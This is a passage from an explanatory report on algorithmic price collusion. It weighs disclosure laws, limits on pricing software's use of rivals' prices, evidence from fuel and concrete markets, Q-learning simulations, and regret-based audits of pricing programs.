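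The two suppliers differ in the goal they give the software. An investigator could look for evidence of that goal in the code or the recommendations. Limits on data may still help in some markets, for instance by hiding discounts that competitors would otherwise punish, but they don't prevent a supplier from aiming for high prices.

In 2018 Harrington suggested the more direct approach of prohibiting pricing algorithms that have specified collusive properties, as Hartline and colleagues describe in their 2025 paper. Authorities would look for those properties by reading the code or by testing the program under artificial market conditions. Such a rule could apply to the two sellers at 1.78 whether or not they had communicated, but it would work only if officials could recognise a collusive program when they tested it.

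A legislature could instead try to close the gap by treating the programs' reactions to each other as a form of communication. Hartline and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that a complete ban on such implicit communication cannot work. They study programs with almost no regret, meaning that the seller could not have earned noticeably more by systematically replacing some of its past prices with others. In a simplified version of their proof, a seller's market changes halfway through 100 periods. No single fixed choice would earn more than 0 in total, but a program without regret earns at least 25. It can earn this only by adapting its choices to the change, so those choices contain valuable information about the market. In the full proof, the change comes from a competitor that is also learning.

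A ban on all such information would therefore also prohibit programs that just compete well. The proof relies on a specially constructed market. No American law or bill in the table goes that far. Hartline and colleagues describe California's AB 325 and New York's rent law as complete bans on algorithms, but neither is. Their result is a stronger argument against a future rule that forbids programs from responding to each other than against current rules.

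### The case for relying on existing law

Other critics think the new statutes are unnecessary. Terziev and Gulker (2026), in *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws*, argue that the software's effect on renters depends on its data and goals, and that a patchwork of vague laws makes it hard for firms to know what is legal. Truth on the Market's *Legal Challenges to Algorithmic Pricing May Undermine Market-Process Improvements* (2025) warns that broad liability would discourage firms from using software that only helps them keep up with changing conditions. The R Street Institute's *States Should Stop Trying to Regulate AI Pricing* quotes an expert who fears that California's definitions could "accidentally regulate effectively all market transactions".

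That last fear seems exaggerated, because AB 325 requires an agreement or coercion as well as a common algorithm. But the general argument has become stronger since 2025, when ProMarket wrote that case-by-case adjudication had faltered. Since then, courts have approved the RealPage decree and the renters' settlement, and the Third Circuit has revived the Atlantic City case, all under antitrust law that predates the software. Morrison Foerster reports that the Department of Justice has told companies to find out what data goes into their pricing tools, where the recommendations go, and whether the process involves competitors' non-public information. Companies can follow that advice without a new statute.

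These cases are good evidence that existing law can deal with a shared supplier that pools confidential data, but they provide no evidence that it can deal with separate programs that learn from posted prices. A company that owned one of the two programs charging 1.78 could still answer all of the Department's questions correctly.

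## Does disclosure help?

Disclosure is one of the mildest remedies for high algorithmic prices, because sellers can still charge what they like. But disclosure can mean any of four duties, and some of them give more useful information to competitors' pricing software than to buyers.

| What sellers disclose | What buyers gain | What rivals' software gains |
|---|---|---|
| A notice that an algorithm set the price | A warning, but no cheaper offer | Almost nothing |
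| Every seller's current prices | An easy way to find the cheapest seller | A fast, complete record of price cuts |
| The pricing algorithm, to everyone | Little, unless somebody interprets it for them | The seller's response to prices that nobody has tried yet |
| The pricing algorithm, to a regulator in confidence | Nothing directly | Nothing |

Confidential disclosure hides the algorithm from rivals, so its value depends on what officials can learn by inspecting and testing the algorithm. The other three forms put information into the market, where buyers and pricing software can respond to it.

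### Telling buyers that an algorithm set the price

New York's disclosure law took effect on November 10, 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect* (2025). Under the New York State Senate's *Section 349-A Pricing* (2025), a seller must display a notice near the price if an algorithm set that price using data linked to a particular consumer or device. The notice must read "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Customers may have seen it on food delivery apps, according to Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price*. Insurers, banks and discounts for existing subscribers are exempt. If a seller ignores a warning letter from the state's attorney general, a court can impose a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation.

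The law covers sellers that charge some customers more than others, so it doesn't apply to the two sellers at 1.78, whose programs keep prices high without personal data. Duane Morris' *New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Is in Effect* (2026) distinguishes personalised pricing from algorithms that respond to general market conditions such as demand, supply or inventory. But a seller that competes hard by offering personal discounts may have to display the notice. The notice is therefore a poor guide to whether a price is above the competitive level.

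The federal bill S.232 would require a broader notice that would cover both sellers. But buyers would see it on both products and could avoid it only by buying nothing. Suppose the notice reduced each product's appeal as much as a 0.10 price increase would. The competitive price would fall from 1.473 to about 1.463, and the monopoly price from 1.925 to about 1.853. Once the programs had learned the new demand, the sellers would still have about three-quarters as much to gain from high prices as before. Each program would still have the same information about its rival, so it could respond to a price cut as it always had.

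Owners could adapt to the New York law more simply, by removing personal data from the software and dropping the notice. The software could keep learning from competitors' prices.

The best evidence on how buyers use disclosed information comes from laws that made prices public, rather than from warning labels. The effect of those laws depended largely on whether buyers used the information to find a cheaper seller, which the New York notice doesn't help them do.

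### Publishing every seller's prices

Danish concrete producers used to publish list prices but give secret discounts, which averaged a quarter or more of the list price. In October 1993 the competition authority decided to publish what they actually charged, hoping that builders would shop around. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, studied the figures for two grades of concrete from 18 plants. Average prices rose by 15–20% within a year, while general inflation was 1–2%.

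The change was clearest around Aarhus. The authority released its first figures on April 8, 1994, and prices at four plants there rose by 20–25% between April and July. Prices had previously varied by up to 30% around their average, but this variation narrowed to 2–4%, and the largest discounts disappeared. The figures were typically three months old when published, but this delay did not protect buyers.

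Albaek and colleagues considered whether a recovery in construction could explain the increase. Concrete production grew by almost 20% in 1994, but it remained below its 1991 level, and the plants had plenty of spare capacity. The price of cement, the main ingredient, fell. However, the researchers had no prices from before publication and none from regions where the authority published nothing. The Danish case is good evidence that publication can raise prices, but it doesn't reliably show by how much. The authority stopped publishing in 1996.

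Chile is a better comparison because its petrol-price website covered the country in stages. The capital region joined in March 2012 and the last regions in July. Stations had to report a new price within 15 minutes of changing it at the pump. Luco (2018), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, compared stations in six cities before and after their region joined. Margins rose by about 6.5 pesos a litre, or 9%, and most of the increase had appeared by August 2012.

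The average conceals large differences between areas, with margins rising by around 12% in the poorest and falling by about 4% in the richest. Luco also had records of where people used a smartphone app to search for petrol prices. Margins tended to be higher in areas with a little searching than in areas with none, but they declined again where people searched a lot. This relationship may not be causal, and the records did not show whether the searchers were drivers or station managers checking on rivals. The comparison between regions also lasted only a few months, until the website covered everyone.

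Fuel prices fell in Germany after stations had to start reporting them to the database that Assad and colleagues later used. The duty began on August 31, 2013, and the Bundeskartellamt passes the prices to apps and websites (*Market Transparency Unit for Fuels*). Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2023), in *Whom to Inform about Prices?*, compared German stations with French ones, which had reported their prices since 2007, and gave more weight to the French stations whose earlier price movements best matched those in Germany.

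Publishing fuel prices in Germany lowered petrol prices by an estimated 2.7% and diesel prices by an estimated 1.8%. For petrol, that was about 3 cents a litre, compared with a typical gross margin of 10.7 cents. The effect peaked in January 2014, when public interest in price apps was high, and then settled at 1–2%. Drivers had reported the German prices from before the law to an app, so those prices may not have been fully representative.

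Other estimates mostly agree. Horvath, in *Germany's Market Transparency Unit for Fuels*, found that margins fell by 1–2 cents, and Breiderhoff and Dewenter found that prices fell by 2–3 cents. One comparison of 27 European countries instead found that both petrol and diesel prices rose. But when Montag and colleagues compared Germany with 26 other EU countries as a check, they still found a fall.

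### Who makes more use of the information?

In Germany, the large integrated oil companies already knew their rivals' prices before the database existed, because they required their stations to check local competitors several times a day, so drivers had much more to learn from publication than stations did. In Denmark, by contrast, sellers learned of their rivals' secret discounts through publication.

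In the two-seller market, a seller that cuts its price from 1.925 to 1.662 earns more until the rival reacts. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a rival that responds by charging the competitive price for ever, the cut is profitable only if the rival takes at least nine periods to notice it. A price feed that reduces the delay to one period makes the cut a clear loss.

That calculation assumes that every buyer notices the lower price. If only half do, and the others buy as before, the seller earns 0.327 per period after the cut, less than the 0.3375 it earned before. Telling the other half would make the cut profitable again, at least until the rival reacted. Publishing prices can therefore encourage price cuts by informing buyers and discourage them by informing rivals. Luco uses a model with the same two effects to explain why margins rose in some parts of Chile and fell in others.

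Further evidence from Germany supports the explanation. Diesel drivers cover about twice as many kilometres as petrol drivers, so they have more reason to look for cheap fuel. Before the law, they reported about 64% more prices per car to the app. The same stations sell both fuels, yet prices fell less for diesel, whose buyers had less to learn. ProMarket reports that local prices fell further when radio stations began broadcasting them. *When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices?* (Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter, 2026) reports that publication also works better where there are more sellers.

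*The Effects of Mandatory Disclosure of Supermarket Prices* (Ater and Rigbi, 2018) found that Israeli supermarket prices fell by 4–5% after the government required stores to post them online. Cheap chains used the published comparisons to make their advertising more credible. Luco also cites a study of Italian motorways, where signs showing nearby stations' prices reduced margins by 20% on average.

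Sellers may take much longer than buyers to learn to use published prices. In Perth, Australia, petrol stations had to tell the authorities each day what they would charge the next day. According to research that Luco cites, they took twelve years to learn to coordinate effectively through this system. An evaluation after five years could have missed the most important effect.

### When software reads the feed

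Pricing software can shorten that learning period and react to a price cut within minutes. Most drivers buy fuel only occasionally and have limited time to compare prices. A price feed that mainly helped buyers when station staff checked prices by hand could therefore help sellers more once software reads it.

In Germany, pricing software may have reversed the benefit of disclosure. Publishing petrol prices in a database reduced margins by around 3 cents a litre in 2013 and 2014. Assad and colleagues estimated that margins later rose by about as much in two-station markets where both stations adopted pricing software. The two estimates cover different stations and years, so they don't prove that software reversed the benefit of the database. But they show that an effect measured before sellers had the software may not last after they adopt it.

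Frequent price changes also make published prices less useful to drivers, because the cheapest station on an app may have raised its price by the time a driver arrives. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports that German stations went from one daily price cycle to seven or eight after the database began, and that by early 2026 they changed prices more than 20 times a day. The paper does not attribute this to software.

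Regulators can try to design a price feed that favours buyers. Austria publishes prices only for the cheaper half of stations, which gives a station a reason to cut its price to get on the list. But Breiderhoff and Dewenter found that Austria's later transparency measures ultimately raised petrol prices, so this design may not help buyers. Rivals' software can also read any public feed.

In the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, buyers and algorithms could see every price, yet prices still settled well above the competitive level. Well-informed buyers are evidently not enough to keep prices competitive when sellers are just as well informed and can punish each other's price cuts.

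Publishing prices could help if high prices come from a learning error. In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) study sellers whose programs estimate demand from noisy sales data, then charge the price that seems most profitable in the current period, with small random variations. In one example, the competitive price is about 1.56 and the price that maximizes joint profit is about 2.08. When both programs left the other's price out of their estimates, three runs with the same settings ended differently: one near the competitive price, one near the joint-profit price and one in between. Programs that include rivals' prices learn the true demand, and Wu and Zeevi prove that the prices these programs charge become competitive. These programs also earn more than those that leave rivals' prices out, so sellers have a reason to use published prices.

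This result depends on the programs considering only the current period. Punishing a price cut can protect later profits, which the Q-learning programs take into account and these programs do not. The same feed could therefore correct mistakes in these programs but help Q-learning programs sustain the threat of punishing price cuts.

Withdrawing the information from one seller would not necessarily restore competition either. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, studied a petrol market in which one firm lost access to detailed, frequent data on rivals' prices after an antitrust settlement. Competition weakened and margins rose. They argue that a firm that can't follow its rivals closely is in effect committed to its own price, so the others can safely charge more.

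None of these studies tests what learning algorithms do when a law gives them a new price feed. The Danish and Chilean studies examine markets before such algorithms were in common use, and the main German estimates end in 2014. A direct test would train algorithms with and without the feed, vary the share of buyers who compare prices, and measure prices only after the algorithms had finished learning.

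### Publishing the algorithm

Rivals could learn much more from a published algorithm than from a price list, because they could work out how the seller would respond to prices that nobody had charged yet. Salcedo (2016), in *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion*, argues that this can make collusion inevitable. In Salcedo's model, sellers commit to algorithms in the short run, but over time they can discover their competitors' algorithms and revise their own. Within certain parameter ranges, the sellers' long-run joint profits are close to a monopolist's in every equilibrium.

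Salcedo illustrates the argument with two possible prices. Each seller earns 2 if both charge the high price and 1 if both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 3 and the other earns nothing. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Seller 1 installs "tit for tat", an algorithm that copies its rival's last price. It reacts almost immediately, but seller 1 can replace it only when a chance to revise comes up.
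2. Seller 2 reads this algorithm and chooses its own. A low price would earn it only 1 on the first day, because seller 1's software would quickly match it.
3. Seller 1 gets to revise before the second day with probability μ. If it doesn't, seller 2's low price earns 1 again. If it does, seller 2 earns at most 3. The low price is therefore worth at most 2 + 2μ over the two days.
4. A high price earns 2 on the first day, and 2 again on the second if seller 1 hasn't revised. Even if a revision left seller 2 with nothing on the second day, the high price would be worth 4 − 2μ. That is more than the low price can earn whenever μ is below one-half.
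5. Seller 1 can predict this choice. In a market where both sellers charge the low price, it can therefore raise its own future profit by installing tit for tat and waiting for seller 2 to respond.

The same reasoning works in the standard market if the two prices are 1.473 and 1.925. Seller 2 does better with the high price, even in the worst case, as long as seller 1's chance of revising is below about 63%.

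The argument depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that seller 2 can read seller 1's algorithm, since otherwise it wouldn't know that seller 1 would match a high price. The second is that seller 1 is slow to revise the algorithm. If seller 1 could rewrite it at any moment, it could wait for seller 2 to commit to the high price and then undercut. The argument also assumes that the owners are far-sighted enough to choose software for its effect on their rival's choice.

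Lamba and Zhuk (2022) reach a similar result for algorithms that set a seller's price based only on the rival's price. These algorithms respond quickly, and sellers get chances to revise them at random times. With two possible prices and standard profit functions, the only equilibrium outcome is monopoly pricing. With more prices, both sellers always expect to earn more than under competition, and at least one eventually earns close to the monopoly profit or more.

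A rival could discover such a simple rule without a disclosure law by charging each price on the list once and watching the response. Publication would matter more for complicated software, such as a Q-learning policy with 225 states or a neural network.

For learning software, the effect of disclosure depends on what the seller must publish. A Q-learning program's source code would reveal little about what it had learned, but a frozen copy of its policy would reveal all its responses. That copy would soon be out of date if the program kept learning. A regulator might prevent this by requiring sellers to keep to the published version for a month, but the software would then be both public and slow to change, which are the two conditions Salcedo's argument needs.

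Publication could also remove an obstacle to collusion. Frozen policies tend to stop colluding when they meet unfamiliar rivals, but if competitors had to publish their policies, a firm could train its software against the rival it would face.

On the other hand, rivals could exploit a published policy. A program that read the win-stay, lose-shift policies in Werner's experiment might immediately find the weakness that some participants discovered by playing. The owner of the exploited software might then switch to a more competitive policy, or to a version of tit for tat that is harder to exploit. Theory doesn't settle which would happen with learning programs, since the models of Salcedo and of Lamba and Zhuk assume that owners choose their algorithms strategically. Their results don't test a duty to publish, but they are a good reason to test one before giving competitors access to each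 other's pricing code.

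## Does it help to stop algorithms from watching rivals?

If published prices help pricing software respond to a rival's price cut, a regulator might forbid the software to use rivals' prices. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, explains why this should work in a simple market. Two sellers each choose a high or a low price. Each earns 4 if both choose high and 2 if both choose low. If they choose differently, the seller with the lower price earns 6 and the other earns 1.

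As in the earlier examples, only the threat of a later response can make the high price worth charging. Harrington observes that in every stable pair of policies with high prices, each program's price depends on its rival's last price. If neither program can react to the other's past prices, a price cut doesn't reduce later profits, so the low price is best in every period. The rule would ban policies that depend on the rival's past prices but leave each program free to charge either price.

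In a footnote, Harrington warns against applying this rule to real markets. Competitive sellers also use rivals' prices, to estimate demand and keep up with market conditions. Harrington would judge any prohibition by its likelihood ratio, the probability that it catches a collusive program divided by the probability that it catches a competitive one. A rule that caught 95% of collusive programs and 80% of competitive ones would have a ratio of only about 1.2.

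Harrington compares stopping algorithms from watching rivals to preventing lending software from discriminating by race. Software that is not given an applicant's race may still infer it from address, income and education. A pricing program might find substitutes for a rival's price in the same way, so a ban needs testing. The article proposes testing it by rerunning the learning algorithms with the forbidden policies excluded.

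### A program that punishes itself

Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, came close to running that test. Each of two Q-learning programs saw only its own last price. The learning rate, discount factor and exploration schedule were the same as in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, but the programs had five possible prices instead of 15. Product differentiation was also lower, at 0.05 instead of 0.25, so buyers switched more readily to the cheaper seller. Over 100 sessions, prices and profits were closer to the monopoly level than to the competitive one.

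Courthoud then made one program undercut its rival for one period. The rival could not see the cut and left its price unchanged. The first program lowered its price further in the next period, then returned to the high price. On average, it earned more during the cut and less in the periods just after.

An example shows how this can keep prices high. The demand formula used throughout, with differentiation of 0.05, gives a competitive price of about 1.10 and a monopoly price of about 1.89. Suppose both sellers have settled at 1.80. Each then earns 0.396 per period, which is worth 7.93 in total at a discount factor of 0.95.

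1. Seller 1 charges 1.60 while exploring. Seller 2 stays at 1.80, almost every buyer switches, and seller 1 earns 0.589.
2. Seller 1's state is now "my last price was 1.60". In that row of its table, 1.10 has the highest estimate, left over from a time when both programs were choosing mostly at random. Seller 1 charges 1.10 and earns only 0.100, even though it serves the whole market.
3. The row for 1.10 leads back to 1.80, and profit returns to 0.396. The value of being in the 1.60 row is therefore 0.100 + 0.95 × 7.93 = 7.63.
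4. The estimate for cutting from 1.80 to 1.60 moves towards 0.589 + 0.95 × 7.63 = 7.84. This is less than 7.93, so seller 1 keeps charging 1.80.

The cut looks unprofitable only because of the price seller 1 charges next. If it charged 1.60 again, it would earn another 0.589, and it could keep earning that for as long as seller 2 stayed at 1.80. But the program can discover this only by choosing 1.60 at random twice in a row. Once the exploration rate has fallen to 1%, it picks 1.60 by chance about once in 500 periods, and twice in a row about once in 250,000. If this exploration schedule continued indefinitely from that point, the program would test a single cut about 500 more times and would probably never test charging 1.60 twice in a row. Even a successful test would move the estimate only 15% of the way.

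This mechanism depends on buyers switching readily. In the standard market, with differentiation of 0.25, a seller whose rival charges 1.925 earns 0.368 at the competitive price of 1.473 but only 0.3375 by matching its rival, so a period at the competitive price would not be a punishment. Other learning errors could still keep prices high in that market, but Courthoud's result does not show what the ban would do there.

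### Different rivals and starting values

Self-punishment is a mistake that a rival can exploit if it is still learning. When Courthoud froze one program and restarted learning in the other, the restarted program found a more profitable policy. Courthoud develops this result into a test for collusion. An owner who noticed that the rival never reacted could also find a more profitable policy by hand.

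When both policies are frozen, a program that responds only to its own past prices follows the same path whatever its rival charges, so switching to an unfamiliar rival cannot disrupt its coordination. This helps to explain why the own-price programs that Eschenbaum and colleagues trained could keep prices high against new rivals. When the researchers restarted such programs from random initial states with their old partners, the programs generally returned to a single stable outcome. Eschenbaum and colleagues present limiting programs to their own past prices as something firms might choose to make collusion more robust, so a regulator who imposed this limit on every seller would be coordinating their software designs for them.

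It is less clear how much the starting values matter. Courthoud set each price's starting value to the profit it would earn on average, forever, against a rival pricing at random, and tested no alternative. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that, in programs that do watch rivals, many estimates away from the settled prices keep their starting values or reflect only a few trials. Higher starting values would make a program try neglected prices until its estimates for them fell, which might reveal that repeated undercutting is profitable. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also cite later work by Calvano's group in which optimistic starting values led to spurious high prices. Settling this would require repeating the own-price experiment with several sets of starting values.

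Their audit also raises a doubt about the reasoning behind the ban. They forced one program in each of 1,024 settled pairs to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the rival cut its own price, much as it did after an undercut. They then calculated the best possible policy against a partner whose policy was held fixed. It would increase discounted profit by 17.5% on average, or by 10.4% in five pairs trained until their policies had settled. A single undercut was usually unprofitable, but a longer plan that the programs had never tried was profitable. If prices stay high partly because programs have not found the profitable deviation, hiding rivals' prices will not necessarily help them find it.

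The collusion index fell to 0.19 when Calvano and colleagues removed all memory from their programs. That is a stronger measure than a ban on watching rivals, which would leave programs with access to their own past prices.

### Reading a rival's price from sales

Most real programs would also keep their own sales figures, which can reveal what a rival charges. In the standard market, seller 2 can rearrange the demand formula to find seller 1's price from its own price $p_2$ and share of buyers $q_2$:

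$$p_1 = a - \mu \ln\!\left[e^{(a-p_2)/\mu}\left(\frac{1}{q_2}-1\right) - 1\right]$$

If seller 2 charges 1.925 and its share falls from 36.5% to 21.7%, the formula gives 1.662, exactly the price seller 1 cut to in the earlier example. A learning program could react to the drop in sales without the formula.

In a real market, sales also vary with the weather, advertising and chance, so the inference would be less reliable. That may weaken collusion without ending it. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) lists a 2021 study of imperfect monitoring by Calvano's group among the extensions that found algorithmic collusion to be robust. A regulator could prevent this inference only by also banning the use of a seller's own sales data, and then the software could hardly learn what buyers want.

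### When ignoring rivals causes the error

Some pricing software needs rivals' prices as an input to reach competitive prices reliably. The demand-estimating programs that Wu and Zeevi studied could settle almost anywhere between the competitive price and the joint-profit price when they left rivals' prices out. For example, a seller that raises its price by 0.10 might lose 0.10 units of sales but gain back 0.04 if its rival does the same. A program that leaves out the rival's price misestimates how its own price affects sales, and the size of the error depends on how closely the two prices move together.

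Let $r$ be how far the rival's price tends to move when the seller's own price moves by 1. If $r$ is the same for both sellers, their long-run price follows from the equations in the paper:

$$p = \frac{2.5}{1.6 - 0.4r}$$

| Movement of the rival's price ($r$) | Estimated loss of sales from a 0.10 increase | Long-run price |
|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 0.10 | 1.56 (competitive) |
| Half as far (0.5) | 0.08 | 1.79 |
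| Equally far (1) | 0.06 | 2.08 (joint-profit maximum) |

Programs that use rivals' prices learn the true figure of 0.10. If a ban stopped them from using those prices, the outcome would depend on how the programs explore. If exploration fades at similar rates, prices end up above the competitive level in many of Wu and Zeevi's simulated markets. If one seller explores much more than the other, prices cluster near the competitive level. If both keep varying their prices independently, Wu and Zeevi prove that prices become competitive under certain conditions, and their simulations suggest this also happens more widely. The constant variation slightly reduces the sellers' revenue.

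The proofs assume linear demand and programs that consider only the current period, so they don't cover sellers that use rivals' prices to punish.

### When sellers reprice at different times

The best support for restricting information comes from simulations in which the programs don't all reprice at once. Conjeaud and colleagues let each seller in the standard market change its price at random moments. When one seller changes its price, the other does too with probability $q$. At $q = 1$ they always move together, as in most simulations, and at $q = 0$ they never do. The researchers compared three kinds of Q-learning program.

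| What the program bases its price on | Result when sellers never reprice together | Result when they always do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Close to competitive | Collusive unless exploration is high |
| Its own last price and the rival's average price since then | Index barely above that of random pricing; hardly any punishment | Collusive, with punishment |
| Its own last price and the rival's current price | Still strongly collusive, with punishment | Strongly collusive, with punishment |

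Programs with no information about past or current prices can settle on higher prices only if they happen to raise them at the same time. Suppose both charge the low price and their estimates of its value gradually fall. If both switch to the high price in the same period, each earns more, but if only one switches, it loses buyers to the other and soon switches back. When Conjeaud and colleagues changed a two-price market from simultaneous to independent timing halfway through a run, the programs stopped returning to high prices.

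An average mostly hides when a rival cut its price, which makes the cut harder to punish. The current price gives the program something definite to react to, even if the rival changed it some time ago. This agrees with Lamba and Zhuk's model in *Pricing with algorithms* (2022), in which quick responses to a rival's current price make some collusion inevitable. Conjeaud and colleagues conclude that regulators should restrict access to current prices if they can. For example, a platform that controls the data sellers' software receives could supply averages instead.

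The evidence for the two kinds of program that watch rivals comes from only ten runs at each value of $q$. The programs also learned from scratch under each arrangement, so software that had already learned to collude might respond differently. Conjeaud and colleagues did not test programs that remember only their own price, so we don't know whether the self-punishment Courthoud described would persist under independent timing. On an ordinary website, a seller could ignore the averaged feed and have its software read the rival's current price from the page.

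### What should stay legal

The proof by Hartline and colleagues that a ban on all implicit communication cannot work also applies to programs that never observe a rival's action. The programs in the proof learn only from what each of their own options would have earned, so blocking a feed of rivals' data does not make two programs independent.

Hartline and colleagues propose separating information that a program needs for proper optimisation from information that predictably helps sellers coordinate on high prices. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) likewise lists permission to use information and to optimise among the requirements for a good rule. Neither principle is enough to classify a rival's posted price, which Wu and Zeevi's sellers need to estimate demand but the Q-learning programs may use to punish. Valuable information also does not necessarily lead to high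 prices.

Buyers need posted prices to shop around, and an owner whose software is barred from reading them can still look at a rival's website and change the software's settings. Confidential data is different because a competitor's private discounts, occupancy or signed leases are normally available only if the competitor or a shared supplier provides them. Hartline and colleagues single out shared suppliers, common recommendations and pooled sensitive data for closer scrutiny.

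The case for banning such pooling is that a supplier holding several competitors' private data could recommend high prices to all of them on the first day, without any of their programs having to learn how the others react. This case does not depend on whether blind Q-learning programs can collude, because the programs tested by Courthoud, by Wu and Zeevi, and by Conjeaud and colleagues had no confidential data. The data limits in the RealPage decree reflect this concern, and they can be worthwhile even if a ban on reading public prices is not.

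Investigators of a shared supplier can also look directly for an agreement. Economic Policy's *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion* describes Harrington's test for an unlawful agreement to adopt a third party's pricing algorithm. If firms have such an agreement, the algorithm's prices should rise as more of them adopt it, and adopters should charge more on average than other firms. Investigators would need to know which firms adopted the algorithm and what each firm charged, but not what the algorithm had learned about rivals.

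## Can an audit catch an algorithm that keeps learning?

Investigators who find no agreement and no shared supplier can still examine the software and the prices it has set. They could test a program before a seller uses it, analyse its pricing data, freeze a copy and map how it sets prices under different conditions, or retrain it and see whether its behaviour changes. These audits need different kinds of access, and some of their results can go out of date within months if the program keeps learning.

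### Testing before use

Harrington's proposal to ban collusive programs depends on officials recognising one when they run it in an artificial market. Courthoud cites a similar proposal by the legal scholars Ezrachi and Stucke for testing hubs that would separate competitive algorithms from potentially collusive ones. Officials would need a working copy of the program but not the seller's sales records, and they might find a problem before any buyer had overpaid.

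Hartline and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to run such tests. A regulator could announce one protocol with a fixed pass mark and ban every program that fails. Or it could design tests for each market and judge the results case by case. Firms would find the fixed protocol more predictable, but it would rely on a single artificial market, which may not resemble the one where a program will be used.

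The result also depends on the rival in the simulator. Calvano and colleagues' programs looked close to competitive just after the researchers matched them with unfamiliar partners, so an official who tested them only against such a rival, and only briefly, might have passed them. Den Boer and colleagues' simulations showed that the length of the exploration phase matters too. A careful test would therefore run the program against copies of itself and against other programs, and let it learn for a long time in each case. This is feasible because a computer can simulate long periods quickly.

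The number of possible inputs is a harder problem. A Q-learning program that remembers one pair of prices has 225 states, and a tester can try them all. A program that reads the last ten pairs could encounter about 3 × 10²³ different histories, even before it considers costs or the season. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, point out that a test can cover only a tiny part of such a range, and that real inputs may look quite different from simulated ones. They cite the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's warning that testing can reveal a program's errors but can never prove that it has none. Nor can an auditor rely on reading the code instead, because a neural network's code is little help in predicting the prices it will charge.

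A failed test is therefore much more informative than a pass. If the program keeps learning in the real market, a pass applies only to the version that entered the market.

Officials could instead check the learning method. Some methods come with a mathematical proof that the seller's regret will shrink towards zero whatever its rivals do, and the proof remains valid as the program learns. Hartline and colleagues mention a related proposal by the economists Sylvain Chassang and Juan Ortner, who would attach a "pricing wrapper" to each program to ensure that the combination has this property. Officials would still have to decide whether low regret is the right property to require.

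### The regret test

Hartline and colleagues propose auditing the data that a program produces while it is setting real prices. Their test estimates how much more a seller could have earned by systematically replacing some of its prices, if everything else in the market had stayed the same. The measure is called calibrated regret:

$$R = \max_{\sigma}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[u_t(\sigma(p_t)) - u_t(p_t)\Big]$$

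Here $T$ is the number of periods, $p_t$ is the price the seller charged in period $t$, and $u_t(p)$ is the profit the seller would have earned in that period by charging $p$. The symbol $\sigma$ stands for a replacement rule, such as "charge 1.66 wherever the seller charged 1.925, and leave its other prices alone". The formula uses whichever rule would have raised profit the most.

Suppose both sellers in the standard market charge 1.925 in every period, so each earns 0.3375. If one had charged 1.66 while the other stayed at 1.925, it would have earned 0.4117. Each seller's regret is the difference, about 0.074 per period. If both charge the competitive price of 1.473, neither could have earned more by charging a different price, so regret is zero. The table gives the figures for some prices in between, and the text below explains its last column.

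| Price both sellers charge | Regret per period | Unit cost that would make the price look competitive |
|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.60 | 0.005 | 1.14 |
| 1.78 | 0.032 | 1.35 |
| 1.925 | 0.074 | 1.53 |

Regret rises slowly at first as prices increase, so a test with a lenient pass mark would miss moderately high prices. But an official can use the test without knowing why prices are high. The programs that Hansen and colleagues studied kept prices up by mistake, and they too would show regret, because they would have earned more by undercutting.

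Sellers who punish each other's price cuts also fail the test, even though they may not be making a mistake. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a rival that would retaliate, a seller charging 1.925 is right not to undercut. The test holds the rival's prices fixed, so it ignores retaliation. Hartline and colleagues intend this, since they consider prices collusive if they make sense only because of how rivals would later react.

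Their choice bears on a legal difficulty that Judge Breyer raised in a 1988 case, which they quote. He doubted that a court could order a firm to set prices without considering how its competitors would react. The regret test at least lets a regulator measure whether a firm has set prices that way, but it does not settle whether the law should require a firm to ignore reactions that any sensible owner would consider.

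### Why the best single price is not enough

A simpler measure compares the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned over the whole period. Hartline and colleagues show how this measure can miss collusion. In their example, each buyer's values for the two products lie between 0 and 1, unit costs are 0.1 and 0.2, and the competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less, and charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66.

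Seller 1 earns about 0.178 per buyer, slightly more than the 0.177 it could have earned with its best single price. The simpler measure therefore shows no regret. But if seller 1 had charged 0.60 wherever it charged 0.66, it would have earned another 0.013 per buyer, and calibrated regret includes that gain.

Hartline and colleagues prove in their 2025 paper that the simpler measure is not good enough, even when sellers have no special information about buyers. They construct a market in which one seller can lead a common type of learning program to high prices. Both sellers then earn more than under competition, but neither shows any regret by the simpler measure.

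### Unknown costs

A regulator usually knows a seller's prices better than its costs, and the same price can be competitive at one cost and collusive at another. The test therefore calculates regret for every cost in a plausible range and uses the lowest result, which gives the seller the benefit of the doubt.

How much that matters depends on the range of costs officials consider possible. If they know that the unit cost in the standard market is no more than 1.2, a seller charging 1.925 still has regret of at least 0.03. If they can't rule out a cost of 1.53, its regret is zero, because a competitive seller with that cost would charge exactly 1.925 against the same rival. For two sellers both charging 1.78, regret is zero if officials can't rule out a cost of 1.35.

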